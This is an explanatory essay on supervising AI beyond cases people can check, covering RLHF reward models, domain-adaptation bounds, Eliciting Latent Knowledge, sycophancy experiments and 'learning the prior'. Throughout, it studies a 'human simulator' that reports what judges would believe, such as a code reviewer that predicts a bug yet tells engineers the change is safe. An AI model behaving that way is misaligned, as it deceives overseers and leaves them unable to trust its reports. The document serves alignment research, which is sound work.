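# Supervising AI with human judgements beyond the cases people can check

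## Human judgement as a training signal, and the cases people cannot check

Developers use human judgement both to train an AI system and to test whether the training worked. People write sample answers, compare the system's answers and mark its mistakes, and the developers adjust the system until its output fits those judgements. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad. But people also use AI systems for work that nobody can fully check, where human judgements are no longer a reliable guide. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Pfau said that developers usually train on cases where the answer can be verified, use the model on cases where it can't, and "sort of hope that it works out".

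Suppose a software company uses a model to review proposed code changes and report any serious bugs before the changes go in. The company trains the model on changes of about fifty lines, where an engineer can read every line, run the program and establish whether the model's report was right. It then uses the model on changes of twenty thousand lines, which no engineer has the time to check or can understand as a whole. The reports on the long changes may be just as good as those on the short ones, but the company has no direct way to find out.

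### From judgements to a reward model

The best-known way to train on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, divides it into three stages. It starts from a language model that can only continue whatever text comes before. The developers show it demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers, and train it to answer in the same way. For the code reviewer, a demonstration is a change together with the review that a careful engineer wrote of it. (Stronger models now write many of these demonstrations in place of people.)

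The next stage rests on the fact that people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Labellers see two answers to the same request and choose between them. Sometimes they also rate single answers, say from one to five, though developers mostly train on the comparisons. Each human comparison costs a dollar or more, far too much for the number of answers that training has to score. So the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a prediction of what a labeller will choose:

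P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The developers adjust the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

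The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. If 80% of labellers prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap in scores is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points in A's favour, whether A is right or wrong. Lambert notes that the answer a labeller chose is often only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. If most engineers prefer a confident review that misses a bug to a hesitant one that finds it, training will push the code reviewer towards confident reviews that miss bugs. At the extreme, it could become a human simulator, a model that answers with whatever a human judge would believe. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) concludes that people's capacity to evaluate a model's output correctly sets a fundamental limit on RLHF.

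Newer training methods rely less on human labellers, but they don't solve the problem of answers people cannot check. One method rewards a model only when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a test of the code or a match with the known answer to a mathematical problem, so it works only where such a check exists. Another has an AI judge grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular request, but somebody or something still has to know which criteria to include. Lambert reprints a prompt for writing science rubrics that supplies an ideal answer to work from, which isn't available when nobody knows the answer.

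### Three situations that look alike

The ground truth is the correct answer, regardless of what a judge believes. Whether a code change contains a bug, for example, does not depend on what the engineers think. A label is a judgement that somebody has attached to a case. The checkable set, D, contains the cases on which people can tell, reliably and at acceptable cost, whether an answer is right. The uncheckable set, D*, contains the cases on which the model will be used but for which people cannot supply trustworthy labels. A case in D* still has a right answer. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda also assumes that a model's outputs have a quality one could know in theory, even if no judge can discern it straight away.

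Suppose the company randomly holds a thousand of its short changes out of training and tests the finished model on them. Training and test cases then come from the same pool, and statisticians call them independent and identically distributed, or IID. This makes the test result good evidence. If the model errs on 50 of the 1,000, its error rate on further short changes from that pool very likely lies between about 3.5% and 6.5%. This range describes only the average, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 changes will probably not appear in the test.

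Now the company buys a smaller firm whose engineers write in a different programming language. The model receives changes unlike those in its training data, which researchers call a distribution shift, and the old test score no longer applies. But engineers who know the language can still check a short change, so the company can have them label a sample of the new changes, train the model on those labels, and test it again on a fresh sample.

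RLHF already includes this remedy because training itself causes a shift, as the changed model writes answers unlike those labellers compared before. In the loop described in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), developers therefore collect new comparisons of the model's recent behaviour, refit the reward model, train further and repeat. Lambert mentions 14 such stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry less about this kind of shift, since developers can keep training on data from actual use.

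The twenty-thousand-line changes are also new to the model. The company can remove this distribution shift in the same way, by sampling the changes, paying engineers to label them, and training on the labels, since the long changes will then be IID with part of the training data. But the labels record only whether an engineer noticed a bug, and in changes this large an engineer may miss a bug that is there.

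Testing has the same problem. If the engineers mislabel 20 of every 100 long changes, a model that is right about all 100 will match their labels on only 80 and score 80%, while a model that reproduces the engineers' opinions, mistakes included, will score 100%. The company would choose the worse model, and more labels from the same engineers would only confirm the choice. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that direct training on human feedback is not enough for such work, because people's approval is no longer a reliable sign that an output is correct. Joe Carlsmith goes further in his notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, treating large parts of AI alignment as the challenge of coping with changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs directly.

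### Why people cannot check a case

Tasks that are hard to check vary widely, and the differences among them affect what a developer can do about them. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

The most ordinary reason people cannot check an output is its length, and software companies already have this problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), writing from OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that autonomous systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reported that at Meta the amount of code per human-merged change rose by 106% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code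 Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company and found that the number and size of AI-assisted changes added to reviewers' burden. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. That survey was sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, and it measured confidence rather than how many bugs reviewers miss.

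With enough engineers and enough months, the company could in principle audit a long change, but it could not audit all of them. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic likewise thought, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), that reviewers at the time sometimes needed AI help with long records of a model's behaviour because there was so much to read, not because the records were beyond human understanding. Where cost is the only obstacle, a developer can at least pay people to establish the ground truth for a small sample.

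Money helps less when the judges lack expertise. AISI's example is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Running the code often settles this, but it shows what the program does with the inputs somebody tried, so it can miss a security hole that appears only with an input nobody thought of.

Other answers are hard to check because their consequences come late or stay hidden. Sometimes people can judge these answers by waiting. The forum post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the example of a document on company culture, which is hard to grade on its own but whose value might eventually show in profits. In other cases, the test itself is dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does.

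Finally, people may have no agreed criterion of success. The terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" come from a November 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues develop them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise buses in photographs, though hardly anyone could write down exact rules for what counts as one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for a task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Working out what a body of research implies is often such a task.

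The uncheckable set is wider than that category. D* also includes precise questions that take too much work to answer, such as whether a twenty-thousand-line change will ever crash the program. Whether the change's design will cause trouble for years to come is a fuzzy question, and probably hard to supervise. For fuzzy software work, *benchmarking real work* proposes human grading as a gold standard, such as asking a program's maintainers whether they would accept a change. This standard is only as good as the maintainers' judgement, so it works for many changes but doesn't help with those they systematically misjudge.

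### Random and systematic error

A judge who makes many mistakes can still be useful for training. What matters more is whether different judges make the same ones.

Suppose a long code change contains six serious bugs, and each engineer who reviews it reports a count. Engineers get tired, skip a line, or mistake something harmless for a bug. These errors are random, meaning they go in both directions and differ from one engineer to the next. If a single engineer's count is typically off by two bugs, the average of n independent counts will typically be off by 2/√n, which is one bug for four engineers and a fifth of a bug for a hundred. The average therefore approaches six as more engineers review the change.

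Now suppose that two of the six bugs appear only when the change runs alongside another program, which none of the engineers has seen. Everyone misses those two. This is a systematic error, one that recurs in a predictable direction. A hundred engineers will now report about four bugs on average, give or take a fifth, and ten thousand engineers will report four with still greater precision. In general, if b is the error that all judges share and σ is the typical size of their independent slips, the expected squared error of the average is

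b² + σ²/n

If b and σ are both 2, this is 8 for one engineer and 4.04 for a hundred, and adding more engineers never brings it below 4.

Adding voters to a yes-or-no vote makes the result less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 25 engineers independently judge a code change. If each has a 70% chance of judging it correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the change contains a bug so subtle that each has only a 30% chance of spotting it, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to many labellers' choices has the same problem, because it learns what those choices have in common, including shared mistakes.

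AISI's agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in training signals. One of its open questions is whether developers could get more accurate signals by pooling many raters' judgements and giving more weight to confident raters. Pooling corrects for mistakes that raters make independently. Weighting by confidence could also reduce an error that most raters share, but only if those raters are less confident than the few who don't make it.

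Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-generated preference data is the reverse. If that held everywhere, buying more human labels would be worthwhile. But the rule only compares human labels with AI labels, and low bias is in doubt for the cases people cannot check. Lambert also describes biases that human labellers pass on to models, such as a preference for longer answers and for answers that agree with them.

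Agreement among experts does not remove the doubt either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium, the luminiferous aether, and Bowkis and colleagues use this to show how a whole field can misjudge a question. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have produced the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They had the time and means to test it, but the software company may learn what all its engineers missed only when the program fails.

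## Why labels on checkable cases do not settle behaviour on the rest

The software company can fully trust one kind of evidence, the model's record on short changes. Suppose it draws 10,000 short changes at random, engineers establish the truth about each, and the model made no mistakes. If the model's true error rate on such changes were p, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on short changes is below roughly three in 10,000. The company doesn't need a theory of how the model works to conclude this, as long as it drew the changes at random, judged them correctly, and hasn't changed the model since.

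The figure is still an average, and even a test this large can miss a rare failure. If the model fails only on the one in 50,000 short changes that touches the program's encryption code, the company will probably release the model, and an attacker who noticed the flaw could submit only changes of that kind.

The clean run implies nothing about long changes. For any model that passes, there could be another that gives the same verdict on every change under a thousand lines and the opposite verdict on every longer one. Both would have the same record on D. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the usual guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample can stray from the average of the pool it came from. The inequality does not apply when the sample comes from one pool and the developer wants to know about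 another. To draw conclusions about D* from results on D, the company has to assume something about how the two are related.

### A bound from one set of cases to another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such an assumption has to supply. They considered a yes-or-no classifier that learns from labelled cases in a source domain and then has to work in a target domain. Here the source is D, the target is D*, and the classifier answers whether a change contains a serious bug. Let H be the class of rules that training could produce. Then, leaving out a correction for finite samples, every rule h in H satisfies

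ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the rule's error rate on the target, which the company wants to know. The term ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate on the source, which the company has just measured.

Any two rules in H disagree with each other at some rate on D and at some rate on D*. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules in H. If two rules agree on every short change but disagree on 30% of the long ones, the middle term is at least 30 percentage points. This term requires no labels, because it depends only on whether rules agree with each other. Ben-David and colleagues estimated a simpler version of it by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source cases from unlabelled target cases. The better that classifier does, the larger the divergence.

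The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any rule in H, where a rule's joint error is its error rate on D plus its error rate on D*. If λ is large, no rule in H has a low error rate on both sets, so training on D cannot find one.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On a long change, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or h disagrees with h*, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on D*. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on D by at most ½ d(S, T). On D, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the errors of h* on D and D* sum to λ.

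For the code reviewer, suppose H contains a rule that flags every change over a thousand lines and a rule that flags nothing. These rules agree on every short change and disagree on every long one, so the middle term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing about the model's error rate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), which derives a related bound, describes its terms as a sufficient condition for success, so the model may still do well without meeting it.

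The company could try to shrink the divergence by cutting each long change into fifty-line pieces that look just like short changes and having the model review them one by one. The middle term would then be close to zero. But suppose 10% of the pieces would be harmless on their own but cause a crash in combination with code elsewhere in the same change. A rule that depends only on the piece has to give the same verdict in both settings, so it is wrong about those pieces in one of them, and λ is at least 10%. A model with a perfect record on short changes will misjudge a tenth of the pieces. The 2019 paper makes the general point that low source error and similar inputs are not enough for low target error unless the correct labelling rules are also close.

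Nobody can measure λ without correct labels from D*, because one of its two parts is an error rate on D*. The engineers' verdicts on long changes can't replace those labels, since a rule that copied the engineers' mistakes would seem to make none. Ben-David and colleagues remarked that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a source classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term". In their experiments on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was negligible, since words of praise are much the same for books and for kitchenware. That was sensible, and anyone who doubted it could read some kitchenware reviews and count the errors. Methods for estimating accuracy without labels also need an assumption in place of λ, but on D* nobody can check it by reading examples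 and counting errors.

### Information people cannot train a model to report

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished accessible from inaccessible information in a 2020 essay called *Inaccessible Information*. Rohin Shah summarised the distinction in the Alignment Newsletter that June. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also answers correctly about it, which Christiano called transfer. For example, a model that has learned to predict what happens in a day may also predict what happens in a month. All other information is inaccessible.

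In the essay's main example, a model can learn to predict what a person named Alice will say because people can compare each prediction with what she then says. To predict well, the model will probably build some representation of what Alice is thinking. But people have no correct answers to "What is Alice thinking?" to train it on, and no obvious way to read the answer out of the network. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) repeats other examples from the essay. People can check what a computer screen shows, but not so easily whether the computer is compromised. They can check whether an argument convinces them, but not always whether it is correct. In the code reviewer's case, anyone can check whether a change passes the existing tests, but nobody can reliably check whether a long change is safe.

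Flint illustrates what goes wrong when people try to train for the inaccessible half with an imagined world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its inhabitants train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, so they train the network to produce a description. Since they don't know the laws of motion, they can't reward a description for being true, only for being short and plausible. The network therefore learns to write short descriptions that people find plausible.

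Christiano named this behaviour the instrumental policy, which is to produce whatever output will score best for each input. If the score comes from human judgement, a model that follows this policy is a human simulator. When asked whether Alice is happy, it works out which answer the questioner would find most believable. On questions people can check, that answer is usually the true one, so the policy scores well throughout training.

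According to the essay, giving the most believable answer may also be simpler to learn than reporting honestly. To report honestly on Alice's state of mind, a model needs extra machinery to turn its internal representation into words. To give the most believable answer, it only has to predict what the person asking will approve of, which it may already be able to do. A weak model would do this badly because it doesn't understand its judges well enough, but Christiano expected that disadvantage to disappear by the time models reached human level.

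Christiano argued that a developer who avoided the problem by asking only accessible questions would leave too much of what matters unmeasured. He imagined a company that relies entirely on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on an easily recorded number. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests would not measure maintainability or goodwill.

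### Two reporters with the same record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the idea into a research problem for the Alignment Research Center. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault, which has a camera and many moving parts. One component of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and computes what the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for action sequences whose videos they would approve.

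Some action sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good, so people watching it see no sign of the theft. The predictor must have computed something about the picture, since it correctly predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on staying ahead of a system whose search keeps finding ways around them.

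Instead, they add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about the other scenes.

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assumed that both the predictor and the human judge reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilistic links between them. The predictor's net might have a variable for what lies at each point in space, and the person's net a single variable for where the diamond is. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's by finding the point that holds the diamond, then reports whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the predicted video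 and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues granted that real networks are much messier, but thought a training method worth trusting should at least work in the simple case.

In the code example, the predictor is a network that has learned to predict how the program will behave after a change, including any crashes. The company adds a reporter that answers whether the change contains a serious bug, and trains it on the engineers' labels for short changes.

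| Change | What the network has computed | What an engineer would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lines, a loop that runs once too often | Bug | Bug | Bug | Bug | Bug |
| 50 lines, harmless | No bug | No bug | No bug | No bug | No bug |
| 50 lines, a bug the engineer overlooked | Bug | No bug | Bug | No bug | No bug |
| 20,000 lines, two distant parts that together corrupt saved files | Bug | No bug | Bug | No bug | None |

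The reporters give the same answers on the first two rows, so they have the same training error, and adding a million more such rows would not change that. Their answers differ on the last row, where the company has no trustworthy label. The third row should not occur in D, but real data always contains a few labelling mistakes, and each one favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because their argument works even if every label is correct.

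A direct translator can also be wrong, because it reports what the network has computed. If the network missed the bug, the translator will miss it too. The report therefore counts a case as a failure only when the network has the answer and the reporter gives a different one. For example, a network might predict corrupted files on Tuesday while its reporter reports to the engineers that the change is safe.

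The bound of Ben-David and colleagues quantifies the difficulty. Suppose engineers would misjudge 20% of long changes and the network has found every bug. The direct translator is then right everywhere, so λ is zero. But the two reporters agree on all of D and disagree on 20% of D*, so the middle term is at least 20 percentage points for any class of rules that contains them both. The bound therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below 20% on long changes, even with a long, error-free record on short ones.

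Better labels are the natural remedy, and the report considers several kinds. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. The software company could do the same by asking an engineer to plant bugs in long changes. The engineer knows where the bugs are, so the labels are correct even when every reviewer misses the bugs. A reporter that copies an ordinary reviewer will therefore score worse.

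Christiano and colleagues responded by describing a better simulator. Suppose people know of a hundred ways to attack the camera. The operator uses one of them, and an observer checks for three others, finds no trace of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred, answers correctly in this case and in every other case that the operator could set up. It goes wrong only on an attack that depends on something no person understands. Planting bugs is still worth the company's money, because it adds to D many long changes that resemble the ones in use, but it doesn't help with kinds of bug that no engineer would think to plant. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the operator AI assistants, and they find a counterexample to that too, because training a network to predict may take far fewer resources than training one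 to explain.

### Whether the human simulator is simpler

If both reporters fit all the labels, the outcome depends on which one training tends to find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which neural networks learned simpler functions earlier in training. Much therefore depends on which reporter is simpler, and Christiano's writings include arguments for each answer.

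The 2020 essay assumes that a model needs to learn little more to simulate a human, because it already predicts people. The 2021 report begins with the opposite assumption, that the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to locate a few human concepts in the predictor's net. These assumptions can both be true, because they concern networks with different prior training. A network trained only to predict camera images would have to build a model of its judge from nothing. A language model has already learned to predict what people write from an enormous amount of text, so the essay's assumption seems to fit it better. Christiano, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), gives this reuse of existing machinery as one of two reasons why training might favour simulation over honest answering. The other is predictable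 mistakes in the labels.

The same post argues for optimism on the grounds that models may naturally learn to answer honestly if there is some simple way to translate from their picture of the world into words. Christiano reported that many of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to generalise this way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the hope plausible at first sight, since the network already understands the scene.

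The report replies that a human simulator has to represent only one human model, whose size stays the same however large the predictor becomes. A direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's variables, and that connection may grow longer as the predictor moves away from human ways of thinking. Finding the people in a room is easy if the network represents the room as solid objects, but the translation gets steadily more complicated as the representation moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Past some point the simulator would be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this example isn't realistic and that the progression can't go on for ever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. They gave no estimate of where the crossing point lies for any real network.

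Developers could also reward the reporter for being quick. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the scene to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The objection to this idea is the weakest in the report. The simulator can match the translator's speed only if the human reasoning takes fairly little computation on the training cases, and the report leaves open the possibility that a well-chosen set of hard cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

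Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* list 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. One winning idea uses the example of a thief who raises a false picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth, the picture goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it being raised. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way. A human simulator would report nine thefts and then a safe diamond. Training could therefore penalise answers that change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence, but it completely changes the situation described, so honest answers would change sharply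 too.

The judges found a counterexample of this sort for each of the main families of proposals, and awarded prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples already on their list. This result is less damning than it sounds, because under the report's rules a proposal fails as soon as somebody describes one conceivable network on which it would fail, even if nobody would ever train such a network. The rules suit a search for methods that will still work on systems far beyond human ability, but they don't show how likely the software company's next reviewer is to be a human simulator. Christiano estimated in 2021 that there was about a 50% chance that a method meeting the worst-case standard exists.

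### Correct transfer that nobody can recognise

Shah was less worried than Christiano about inaccessible information. Plans for aligning AI often try to approximate what a person would say after thinking for a very long time, which assumes that human reasoning carries over from short problems to long ones. Shah thought it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would carry over in the same way. The danger would then come mostly from systems that apply good reasoning to the wrong goals. This is a reason to expect the code reviewer's network to find the bug in the long change. It does not show whether the reporter will mention the bug, because that depends on what the reporter learned to do.

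Evan Hubinger raised a different difficulty in the comments on Christiano's essay. The simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly could follow the instrumental policy, so its answers to other questions might be false. Christiano replied that information counts as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly. For example, a model that states a weight for Neptune has made Neptune's weight accessible only if the figure is right. Hubinger accepted the definition but pointed out that it helps little, because without a separate reason to trust the transfer, people have to treat all such answers as suspect, including the correct ones.

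This seems right, and it applies to the optimists' case as much as to the pessimists'. Suppose the company trains two reviewers, and one turns out to be a direct translator and the other a human simulator. The direct translator has generalised honestly, but the company doesn't know which reviewer that is. The two will disagree about some long changes, so the company will at least know where to look, but not which reviewer to believe. If it asks its engineers to decide, they will side with the simulator wherever they share its mistake.

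Flint concluded that the whole approach of setting up a test and searching for a network that passes it is at fault, since people don't design chopsticks or microwave ovens that way. He argued that to know whether a model is honest, people have to understand how it works internally. Probes meant to detect truth in a network's internal activity are one attempt at this. Christiano answered that in AI, designed systems have fared badly against those found by search, and that he saw his job as preparing for the case where search wins. Systems found by search have continued to do better since then. Another commenter, who works on designs with a hand-written and fully legible learning algorithm, added that inaccessible information is just as much of a problem there, because whatever the system learns from its reading is just as opaque.

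The model may also lack the knowledge that people want to extract. Flint assumed that the planet-predicting network had in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they were the most compact way to predict planetary positions. A commenter pointed out that ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without those laws. The code reviewer may likewise flag dangerous changes because they resemble earlier dangerous changes, with no internal account of what would go wrong. If so, any reasons it gave when asked could only be invented, and even a perfect direct translator would have little to report.

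Christiano then proposed that people, rather than networks, should do the extrapolating. More recent work has tried to influence how the network extrapolates. Harris and colleagues attach to each training example a description of whoever is judging it, including that judge's weaknesses. When the model is in use, they tell it that its judge has no such weaknesses. They hope the model will learn how answers depend on the judge, and can then work out what a judge better than any in the training data would reward.

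One of the two experiments by Harris and colleagues resembles the choice between translator and simulator. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for marking the answer wrong and s points for agreeing, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented the judge's suggestibility. Without a description of the judge, the trained model wrongly agreed with the user in 47.9% of cases. When training included descriptions and the test described the judge as 0% suggestible, that rate fell to 21.6% on average, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the judges, so the extra text alone cannot explain it.

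The model had to extrapolate less than this suggests. Whenever s was below 1, honesty earned more reward than agreement, so training included judges who rewarded the truth, and the model could learn how to answer them. The other experiment has a similar limit. The model was trained on political answers that all leaned left or right, each with its slant described, and then had to write without bias, which lies between those slants. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the descriptions and 82.0% for the original model before any slanted training. A judge who misses nothing in a twenty-thousand-line change is unlike any judge in the company's data and does not lie between two of them.

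The addition results also varied a lot between runs. Harris and colleagues trained the model nine times, changing only the random seed. Six runs learned to follow the description of the judge and three stayed sycophantic. The researchers could tell which runs were sycophantic because anyone can check a one-digit sum. The company could discard the runs that fail on short changes, but it would have no labels on long changes to help it choose among the rest.

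## Learning the prior: a proposal to let people rather than networks extrapolate

Many rules fit the short changes equally well, and what a network does on the long ones depends on which of these rules its training finds. A learner's prior is whatever it favours before it sees any data. A network has only an implicit prior. Its training may tend to find the rule with the smallest weights, or the one that its step-by-step adjustments reach most easily. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) argued that none of these tendencies leads to beliefs close to those a person would hold after taking in the same data, and that this is a safety problem. He proposed giving the system a human prior instead. He wrote this a month after *Inaccessible Information* and thought the proposal might resolve the difficulty he had described there, though he said the post was far from a convincing argument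 that the approach is feasible.

### From one forecaster to a few pages of notes

Christiano's example is forecasting. D holds questions from the last few years, whose answers people now know, and D* holds questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, nobody needs machine learning. A forecaster can read all of D, learn from it, and then answer the questions in D*.

Suppose D* contains a million questions, while D is still short enough to read. The forecaster reads D and answers 5,000 questions drawn at random from D*. A network trained on these answers then predicts the forecaster's answers to the other 995,000. Its training questions come from the same pool as the questions it will meet in use, so the ordinary test works again. We can ask the forecaster another thousand randomly drawn questions and count how often the network disagrees. We don't need to know the future to run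 this test, because the forecaster does the extrapolating from past to future and the network only has to match the forecaster's answers.

This network is a human simulator in the sense of the previous section. The developer wants it to answer as a person would, and relies on that person having learned the right lessons from D.

The hard case is a D with billions of examples, when a person has time for only a few pages. Christiano adds a text, Z, which a person reads and takes as given. It might contain some methods for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People answer two kinds of question about it. One is how plausible Z is on its face, which gives Prior(Z). The other is how likely an answer y is for a question x if everything in Z is true, which gives P(y|x,Z). The developer then searches for the Z that maximises

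log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y|x,Z), summed over all (x, y) in D

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of a hypothesis given the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to each observation, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The sum treats the cases as independent once Z is fixed, so a person can judge them one at a time without holding all of D in mind. The best text, Z*, is roughly what a person would have concluded from reading all of D.

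People can't make billions of such judgements, so networks learn to imitate both kinds from samples, and people supply fresh samples as the search reaches new versions of Z. When the search ends, people use Z* to answer a random sample of D*, and a network learns to imitate those answers and answers the rest. No network has to generalise from D to D* by itself at any stage.

One commenter asked whether this only moves the problem to the imitating network, which also has a strange prior. Christiano replied that this does little harm when the developer can draw as many random samples from D* as needed. Another commenter noted that two networks with different designs, trained on the same human answers, would still disagree about some inputs. They would, but the developer can measure how often by collecting more human answers, which is not possible when the only labels come from D.

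It is less clear how definite Z's claims should be. Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people each infected person infects. But the formula picks out a single best text. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a long critical exposition, questions whether the proposal as written could produce anything else.

### A husky on grass

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, restated the idea with a simpler example. The task is to name the dog breeds in photographs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds look like, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In D*, some huskies stand on grass.

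Here Z is a guidebook for labelling. One version might include the rule that a photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Another might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Suppose D has 1,000 photographs, in which only huskies stand on snow and only huskies look like wolves. Suppose also that a labeller who follows either rule assigns 95% probability to that rule's answer, and that before seeing any data, labellers consider the wolf rule a hundred times as plausible as the snow rule.

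| | Snow rule | Wolf rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to D (1,000 × ln 0.95) | −51.3 | −51.3 |
| Prior probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Log prior | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Total | −60.5 | −55.9 |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 5% | 95% |

The two rules fit D equally well, so a network trained on D alone could learn either, and Barnes thought a network's prior probably wouldn't favour the wolf rule. In the table, the human prior does favour it. The labellers then use the winning guidebook to label a random sample of D*. They call a wolf-like dog on grass a husky, and a network learns to do the same.

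The prior matters so much here only because nothing in D favours one rule over the other. A single photograph in D of a husky on grass would favour the wolf rule by ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9 points, so two would have outweighed the labellers' 4.6-point preference if they had preferred the wrong rule. But the photographs that could correct a bad prior are all in D*, which has no labels.

The same reasoning applies to the code reviewer. A rule that judges short changes correctly and approves every change over a thousand lines makes no errors on D. No engineer would find that rule plausible, so it would score lower than one that checks for the same faults in changes of any length. Ben-David and colleagues' bound needs some assumption about how D and D* are related, and here that assumption comes from the engineers' judgement of which rules are plausible.

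Barnes's scheme would also help in Flint's imagined world without Newtonian mechanics, where people could reward a description of the planets' motion only for being short and plausible. People would have to use the description to predict planetary positions, and it would score badly if their predictions were wrong. The laws of motion would therefore score higher than a description that merely sounds good.

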